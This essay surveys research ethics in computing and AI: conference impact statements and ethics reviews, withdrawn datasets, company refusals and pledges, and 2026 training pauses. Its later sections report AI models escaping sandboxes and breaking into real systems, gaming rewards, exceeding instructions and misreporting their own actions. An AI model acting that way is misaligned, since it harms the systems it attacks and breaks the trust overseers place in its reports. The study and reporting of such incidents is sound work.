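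Hecht and colleagues also foresaw that reviewers and authors would disagree about what counts as a harm, and that the first papers reviewed under changing standards would suffer unfairly. They expected some authors to paste in standard wording, but thought even that would be an improvement, since papers almost never mentioned harm.

Joseph Redmon, who created a widely used program for recognising objects in images, told Axios that ignoring the question was moral laziness. A member of the military had approached him at a conference, excited about using the program to analyse drone footage. In his next paper, Redmon added a note about researchers' duty to consider harm. By early 2020 he had stopped this kind of research, and other programmers released the next version of his program within months.

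According to an editorial in its magazine, Communications of the ACM, ACM did not adopt the proposal for its own conferences and later disbanded the academy. In another column in the magazine, a writer recalled Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, complained that computing now had many scattered efforts but no coherent voice, and wanted ACM to lead.

### Reading a code of ethics

ACM first adopted a code of ethics in 1972, and in 2018 it revised the code for the first time in 26 years. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the new version made any difference.

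Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and respond to 11 short dilemmas. Some dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted online, and two were based on recent scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software to cheat on emissions tests. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. About half had first seen a short version of the code of ethics, with a link to the full text. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other group's on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

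The experiment was a narrower test than that result suggests. The researchers told the comparison group that the company had strong ethical standards, so they were comparing the code with a general reminder to behave well. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement. For example, 32 of the 34 students who hadn't seen the code chose to stay late at the office rather than copy data to a personal drive. The groups did differ in other dilemmas, including one about intellectual property in which 35 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 who hadn't. A gap like that can easily arise by chance in 22 comparisons, but a larger sample might have confirmed it. The experiment also recorded only what participants said they would do.

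The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites other work suggesting that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. One likely reason is that such codes often lack guidance developers can act on, as *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) notes.

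Knowledge of a scandal seemed to matter more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching ethics through notorious examples, but they did not randomly assign students to learn about the case, and students who follow the news may already be more cautious.

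### What authors wrote for NeurIPS

The largest trial of Hecht's idea was at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it didn't apply to them.

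The organisers were less clear about how a statement could affect a paper's acceptance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that they promised on one official page that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but warned on another that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds.

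*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest was "Not applicable". Authors effectively opted out in about 10 per cent of papers. They did so in 25 per cent of theory papers and 2 per cent of applications papers, possibly because they found it harder to foresee the effects of abstract work. The rules had excused the theorists, but three-quarters of them still wrote something.

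Authors wrote somewhat more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted 4.6 words meaning "positive" in the average statement and 3.6 meaning "negative", though they call this a crude measure. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and found that some authors mentioned no harms. Others wrote only that the effects depended on how people used the method. About a quarter of the 300 discussed bias and a fifth privacy, but only 6 per cent discussed jobs, one of Hecht's main examples.

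In a survey of 50 researchers that both groups cite, the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Some of those who supported the rule valued the thinking it required, and 16 per cent had asked someone else for help.

The statements show that the rule changed what authors wrote, since very few machine learning papers discussed harm before 2020 and most did under the rule. They are much weaker evidence about whether it changed their research, mainly because authors wrote them after the research was finished. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, computer scientists usually think about bad outcomes only in hindsight, for instance when a conference asks for a statement, and by then it is too late to change course. The collection also covers only published papers, so it would not include a project that someone dropped because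 of the rule.

The longest statement was 4,337 words and came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that could write convincing prose. The statement discussed misuse, bias and energy consumption in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The conference gave the paper one of its best-paper awards, and OpenAI was already offering businesses access to the model. The statement probably helped others understand the risks, but the authors did not treat it as a reason to stop.

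In 2021 new organisers at NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which includes a question on whether authors have discussed possible harms to society. Any such discussion now counts towards the page limit, which the organisers raised by one page. NeurIPS has kept the checklist. Under its 2025 rules, it rejected papers submitted without it, but authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The checklist also includes a question on what safeguards authors have put in place when they release risky models or data, which comes closer to a question about their actions.

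### How often reviewers intervened

NeurIPS also began letting its ordinary reviewers flag papers for ethics specialists to look at. The following figures come from the organisers' own reports.

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged or reviewed for ethics | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 9,400 | 13 reviewed | Four rejected, seven accepted on conditions |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 flagged | One rejected, eight accepted on conditions |
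| 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 500, or 474 by a later count | Rejection or conditions recommended for four dataset papers |
| 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 flagged | No count of rejections |

The number for 2020 is low partly because the specialists saw only papers that had already done well in the technical review. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reprints the organisers' account. Its author wondered what criteria they had used and warned of a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting a paper "because you don't like the outcome".

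The organisers became more lenient the next year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Specialists usually asked authors only to add a discussion of the problem, but sometimes wanted new experiments, a different dataset or limits on access to the code. The organisers accepted eight papers on conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected a ninth because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

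Those conditions are the clearest evidence that the review changed what researchers did. They affected 15 main-conference papers over two years, some of which needed only a fuller discussion of risks. With the five rejections, the total is 20 papers out of more than 18,000. Rejected authors could still post their papers online or send them to another conference. Some authors may have avoided certain subjects because they expected trouble, but these figures don't measure that.

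In a 2021 experiment, the organisers gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one shared paper at most, so the committees weren't flagging entirely at random, but whether a paper received an ethics review depended mostly on who read it. This makes it hard to know whether a low number of interventions means that few papers had serious problems.

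The specialists disagreed as well. When two of them read the same paper, both found a problem in about 39 per cent of cases, both found none in about 35 per cent, and they were split in the rest. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. That may also explain why flagged papers were less likely to be accepted (16 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent overall).

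Better instructions can help with this. At NAACL (2021), a conference on language technology, the organisers gave reviewers a list of ethical questions and asked them to explain each flag briefly. The reviewers sent 8 per cent of the main papers to the ethics committee, nearly three times the rate at NeurIPS that year, though papers on language may raise more ethical problems than the average machine learning paper. The committee's chairs still had to remove some papers that seemed to have been sent by mistake.

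*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes similar trouble. Reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a type of problem, and the ethics chairs had to go through them by hand and found no apparent issue in 103.

The share of flagged papers fell from 4.37 per cent in 2022 to 3.77 per cent in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the organisers had also changed the form so that main-track reviewers had to name a problem before they could flag a paper. Eighty main-track flags in 2022 had named none. Without them, the overall rate that year would have been about 3.6 per cent, slightly lower than in 2023. The only real improvement was in the track for new datasets, where the rate fell from 25 to 11 per cent.

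### Datasets that nobody was supposed to use

Withdrawn datasets are a better test of behaviour, because anyone can check whether a paper used one. In 2019 Duke University took down DukeMTMC, recordings of people walking across its campus, and Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people collected from the web. Both had helped researchers develop surveillance software, and most of the people in them had not agreed to it. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, which contained offensive labels.

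Withdrawing a dataset restricts its release, but only after other people have made copies. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or a third collection of faces. They reported in 2021 that researchers had kept using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after the two were withdrawn, often through modified versions still available under other names. Some researchers may not have known where their data came from. Duke and Microsoft had given up control of the data when they published it, and could not make anyone delete it.

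In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers mostly missed papers that used withdrawn datasets. Bengio and colleagues found these papers only by searching all the submissions for the datasets' names late in the review. They also searched for work on surveillance and artificial faces and voices, and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged. For 2022, the conference published a list of withdrawn datasets for authors and reviewers to consult.

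This rule is much easier to apply than the impact statement because nobody has to predict anything, and two reviewers with the same list should reach the same answer. Authors can also usually comply by repeating the experiment with other data. But NeurIPS has not reported whether authors used the withdrawn datasets less often after the list appeared, and the list covers only harms that someone has already recognised.

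### Making the money wait

Stanford University moved the check to the start of a project. American universities have review boards that must approve research on people, but under federal rules these boards must protect the participants and should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A project to predict crime from public records might never come before such a board.

In 2020 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI introduced an Ethics and Society Review for its own grants. It works in several steps:

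1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society and how they will reduce them.
2. The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merits.
3. A panel from several disciplines, including medicine, philosophy and the social sciences, reads the statements of those proposals.
4. The panel approves a project, or asks the researchers to discuss the risks further and revise their plans.
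5. The institute releases the money only when the panel has finished.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, published results from the first 41 proposals in 2021. In their survey, 58 per cent of responding researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. The panel eventually approved every proposal.

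This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than anything from NeurIPS, because the researchers could still alter their plans and could not ignore the panel. But they were judging their own conduct, and people who have just received a grant may speak well of the review they had to pass to get it. Nobody compared them with similar researchers who had not gone through the review. "Influenced" could cover anything from a new research question to an extra meeting with a community group. The review changed how researchers did their work, but every project went ahead.

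Substitution matters less here than it would for a ban, because a competitor can't undo the improvements a team makes by redesigning its own project. But a team that wanted to avoid the panel could apply to another funder, since the rule covered only grants from participating programmes.

According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford all cited the NeurIPS process as a reason for starting their own reviews. If so, the conference may have influenced what researchers do more through those reviews than through its own decisions.

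### Security research and the Linux patches

Computer security researchers often study attacks by carrying them out, so they can do harm before they publish. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could secretly get a flaw into Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Under false names, they sent its maintainers a few small patches that looked like repairs but would have introduced security holes. They said they stepped in before anyone added the patches to Linux.

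The university's review board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, although the experiment depended on deceiving the maintainers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper. In April 2021, when more suspicious patches arrived from the same research group, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the entire university. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper within a week. Volunteers then had to recheck more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions, most of which were sound.

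The maintainers succeeded because they controlled something the university needed. They had also suffered the harm themselves, so they didn't have to predict it. But the withdrawal came too late to prevent the experiment, and by then the idea was widely known. It mainly affected later research, since other security researchers could see what their university might lose if they ran a similar experiment. The symposium set up a research ethics committee for its next conference.

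USENIX Security, another leading conference in the field, has gone further by requiring every paper under its 2026 rules to include an appendix on ethical considerations. Authors should identify whom the research could affect, including people who never took part in it, and explain what they did to limit harm. They must justify both doing the research and publishing it. Reviewers can recommend rejection on ethical grounds even if the authors broke no law and had their university's approval, which closes the gap that let the Linux study through. Authors still write the appendix after doing the work, but they know in advance that they will have to defend their methods. The rule is therefore more likely than a statement about distant effects on society to influence a planned attack on a live system.

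Harshini Sri Ramulu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a thousand papers that leading security conferences had published in 2024. When authors discussed ethics, they mostly reported approval by a review board, protection for participants and advance warning to the makers of vulnerable products. They seldom weighed the harms of the research against its benefits. Those papers appeared before USENIX Security made a discussion of ethics compulsory in 2025, so they provide a baseline for judging whether the rule changes what authors write. They can't show whether it changes authors' experiments, because conferences do not collect records of projects that were redesigned or abandoned.

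## Refusals, pledges and withheld AI systems, 2018 to 2026

Abandoned work is easier to trace at companies than at conferences, because staff, customers and reporters notice when a company cancels a contract or withholds a product. AI developers have done both several times since 2018, for reasons including a staff revolt at Google and a break-in by OpenAI's own software.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

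In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image recognition software to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google took a small contract to help, and its managers knew the work might embarrass them. In an email about how to announce the contract, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

The press reported the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violates international norms. He added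 that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Staff pressure clearly caused this decision. Greene told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and leaked emails show that managers had hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google also competed hard for machine learning engineers and could not risk losing many. But the same method failed at Microsoft in February 2019, when employees asked the company to drop a contract worth up to $480 million for army headsets and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused.

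Project Maven continued without Google's engineers, and the military got its software from other contractors. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of Maven, and it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the next year.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Some employees objected, but not on the scale of 2018. Staff had less power by then. Google had dismissed about 50 of them in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

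### A boycott and a pledge against autonomous weapons

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A newspaper reported that the centre was joining a global race to build autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In April, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, and more than 50 colleagues from nearly 30 countries announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or work with it until its president promised not to develop weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

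The president, Shin Sung-chul, gave that promise, and Walsh's group called off the boycott within days. Few refusals by scientists have worked so fast. The demand was precise, and a university that wants to rank among the world's best depends on foreign colleagues. But Shin also said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and the boycotters had no means of checking this. If it was true, the boycott obtained a public promise not to do something that nobody at KAIST was doing. The centre stayed open and kept its planned projects, including navigation for large unmanned submarines.

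Three months later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a pledge at a large AI conference in Stockholm. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,000 individuals and about 160 organisations, including DeepMind and its founders, signed at the start.

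Like the physicists who swore off missile-defence money in the 1980s, most signatories were giving up work they had no plans to do. Arms makers had not signed, and several countries went on developing drones that can find their own targets. The pledge was also worded narrowly, so a company could still build many kinds of weapon that keep a human in charge of firing. Hassabis, who signed it in 2018, therefore did not formally contradict it when in 2025 he co-wrote the article defending Google's new policy.

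### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of writing in plausible English. OpenAI published a paper but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version and planned to watch for misuse before going further, an approach that became known as staged release.

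| Date in 2019 | Released by OpenAI | Size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| February | Smallest version | 124 million |
| May | Second version | 355 million |
| August | Third version | 774 million |
| November | Full model | 1.5 billion |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.)

OpenAI held back because of its own forecast of danger, before any incident had happened and without any outside request. Many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

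Others caught up six months into the nine-month experiment. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that since many others could do the same, an open copy would mostly help people learn to detect machine-written text.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, did hold back. He had announced in June that he would release a copy of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. He decided that a norm of caution was worth supporting even if this model was harmless. That norm didn't last long, even for Leahy, who in 2020 co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to copy GPT-2's successor and gave its models away.

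By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay could have given people time to prepare, or the model could have been of little use to criminals. The Brown graduates' copy had been available for more than two months without any known disaster, which favours the second explanation.

OpenAI never made its next model, GPT-3, available for download. From 2020 it sold access through its own servers, so it could watch how customers used the model and cut off those who abused it. This gave OpenAI far more control than staged release had, and also brought in money. A company has both safety and commercial reasons to keep a model on its own servers, so the decision to do so is weak evidence of either motive.

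### Advice on publication, and data behind a door

The GPT-2 dispute prompted the Partnership on AI, a forum that large technology companies had founded in 2016, to work on advice about publishing risky research. Its guidance, published in May 2021, was for researchers, laboratory leaders, conferences and journals. It recommended that laboratories consider a project's possible harms early and praise staff who found them, and that conferences review the riskiest papers separately.

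The Partnership could not make anyone follow its guidance. NeurIPS had started its ethics review a year earlier, so the guidance can't have prompted it, and nobody seems to have counted the laboratories or conferences that changed a procedure as a result. Over the next few years, leading companies became much more secretive about how they trained their models, but they had an obvious commercial reason to do so.

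Biologists using AI found a more practical arrangement, which was to keep a security flaw quiet while it was being fixed. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for a gene for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or in the DNA industry, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could get around this screening. Working only on computers, they redesigned 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants whose genetic sequences looked different but which might still work. The screening programs missed many of them. The team told the programs' makers first and did not make the problem public while the makers wrote updates. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

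The paper explains the method, but readers cannot download the data on the redesigned toxins. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who is asking and why before granting access, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous files. American officials had failed to arrange controlled access of this kind for the bird flu papers in 2012. A private body was able to arrange it because the authors and the journal both agreed.

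The researchers chose to restrict the files themselves after talking to biosecurity specialists, and they gave up very little, since a leading journal still published their paper. But the restriction covers only these files. The design tools are freely available, so a capable biologist could probably produce a similar set of variants from scratch.

### Three letters

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month.

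No laboratory announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he presented this as an existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. In May Google revealed that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In interviews afterwards, many signatories said they had neither expected nor argued for a pause. They had wanted to alert developers and the public, and to give developers who felt trapped in a race an excuse to slow down.

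The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, was more drastic. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch. They came from across the political spectrum, but few of the best-known worked for a company that could build superintelligence. None of those companies changed course because of the statement.

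"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, came from employees of AI companies. akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. About a quarter signed anonymously. The total later rose to 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

In a letter reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warned that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", they wrote, but competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but asked nothing of their employers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More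 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, found that they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself.

The list also differs from the Google letter of 2018 in who signed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People with that much authority hardly need to petition their own companies, and by signing they said publicly that they would not use that authority alone.

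### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to stop if a model was about to reach a threshold of dangerous ability and the safeguards were not ready. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 named such abilities, including helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with safeguards called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment also covered deployment.

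Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. The company added that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that the safeguards for later thresholds might be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

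Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives another reason, which is the substitution problem applied to the company itself. If one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the others would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before it had ever had to stop while rivals carried on.

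The company was fairly open about commercial pressure. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

A duty to delay survives in an appendix, in two situations:

1. Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
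2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

If a rival is close behind and careless, which is the case people worry about most, neither condition applies and Anthropic can go ahead. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is and how safe its competitors are.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some now think that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic argues that it could have kept the old structure and quietly defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have been worse. That is a fair point about honesty, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping requires a large sacrifice, and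 that the company withdrew this one as that sacrifice came into view.

Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build filters, first deployed in May 2025, that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left the filters off for contractors until April 2026 and disclosed this that August.

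### The training pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test ran in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen passwords and other flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nolan notes that Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

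*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to the attack. OpenAI first stopped its research computers from running any leading model that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each type of work resume as it met new security rules. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It shut down and encrypted the research system involved in the attack.

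OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's rules class that ability as "Critical". The two causes probably explain different parts of the delay. *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause to the attack, in which Astra took no part. OpenAI reached its preliminary judgement of Astra on 7 August, then monitored every use of the model with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving it. It held its largest planned training run until 28 August.

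The events leading to Anthropic's pause began with a disclosure by its rival OpenAI. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic started reviewing records of its own tests, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Within a week it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The earliest occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. An outside contractor had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no connection. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

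Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, two weeks before revealing the pause, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed its own safeguards.

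The two companies also stopped things at other times in 2026. The table gives the causes the companies reported, with press accounts for the last row.

| When | What the company held back | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | Staff saw the model gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | New tasks arrived faster than staff could check them |
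| By 20 July | OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures in use that its tests had missed |
| July to August | OpenAI paused training for two weeks, and its largest run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra |
| July to August | Anthropic paused cyber tests and riskier training | Break-ins by Claude |
| September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
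| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

The first two decisions were as much routine quality control as restraint. A model that has learned to fool its graders is also a worse product, and during the April freeze Anthropic found faults in more than a tenth of its training tasks. Still, these decisions may have mattered more than the famous ones. As an experiment, the company later trained a model on 80 such faulty tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other computers, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as serious.

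Both companies' tests had failed to predict the summer's break-ins. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An actual break-in, rather than tests or written thresholds, therefore led to the largest pauses. The bird flu pause had also come only after a scandal.

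The companies also had selfish reasons to act. The police knew about the attack on Hugging Face, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in might have brought lawsuits or new laws. Still, OpenAI wrote that pausing had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

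All this counts against the claim that no developer can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described that claim as the consensus among AI's builders. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra. It did so voluntarily and informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. But a delay of a few weeks is a weak test of the claim. Anthropic stopped some of its own training in the same period, so OpenAI fell behind less than it might have, and neither company has shown that it would wait for months while the other caught up.

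The September pause was shorter still. On 20 September an OpenAI model that should have been offline exploited a network setting to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. In August OpenAI had said staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most urgent kind of alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was of that kind, they missed the target. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its repaired defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

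### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. OpenAI said that the incident of 20 September, which it had disclosed three days before the announcement, involved a different model.

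Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* why the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done more often than the earlier Astra did, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). These faults arose partly because OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and a more persistent model is also more likely to get around obstacles. Jain called this a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

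This is the clearest case since GPT-2 of a developer withholding a finished model on its own judgement, and the evidence is stronger because OpenAI had measured the behaviour instead of guessing how strangers might misuse the model. The commercial sacrifice is harder to estimate. Businesses would not have wanted an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it had not considered catastrophic risks. It also had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Outsiders cannot check the decision because they have only press reports and Jain's summary of the tests.

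Companies also drop models because of cost or quality, so an unreleased system is not by itself evidence of restraint. Anthropic revealed in August that it had a "Model 2" it did not plan to release, but that alone doesn't show why.

### Staff, officials and outside testers

The attack on Hugging Face probably prompted both "Pacing the Frontier" and the summer's pauses. The letter appeared between the attack and the first announcement of a slowdown, but the companies' own accounts do not support the view that it caused the pauses. OpenAI never mentions the letter in its two posts on the pause. Anthropic does mention it, but distinguishes the decisions inside one company that it was reporting from the industry-wide coordination that the signatories wanted.

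Employees may have had influence in less visible ways. Jain signed on the first day, two months before she explained why OpenAI was shelving its new model. Someone in her job can do more to stop a release than several hundred signatories can, but there is no record of the argument inside the company or of whether anyone opposed her.

The US government stopped more than any letter did. In the two months before "Pacing the Frontier", export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted versions. Both companies lost the use of finished products, which neither had given up voluntarily for safety that summer. But Nolan says the administration acted with few rules and little openness, so it is hard to tell what danger it meant to prevent.

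Outside scientists had the most effect when a company had already given them access. The UK AI Security Institute reported one of the incidents behind Anthropic's pause. It knew about the incident because it was running the test. Its later findings had less effect. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack unauthorised targets in simulations. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it made no such attempts in the company's own tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol had made them in 56 per cent of them. The institute's tests were different from OpenAI's, so both results could be right. There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew the model.

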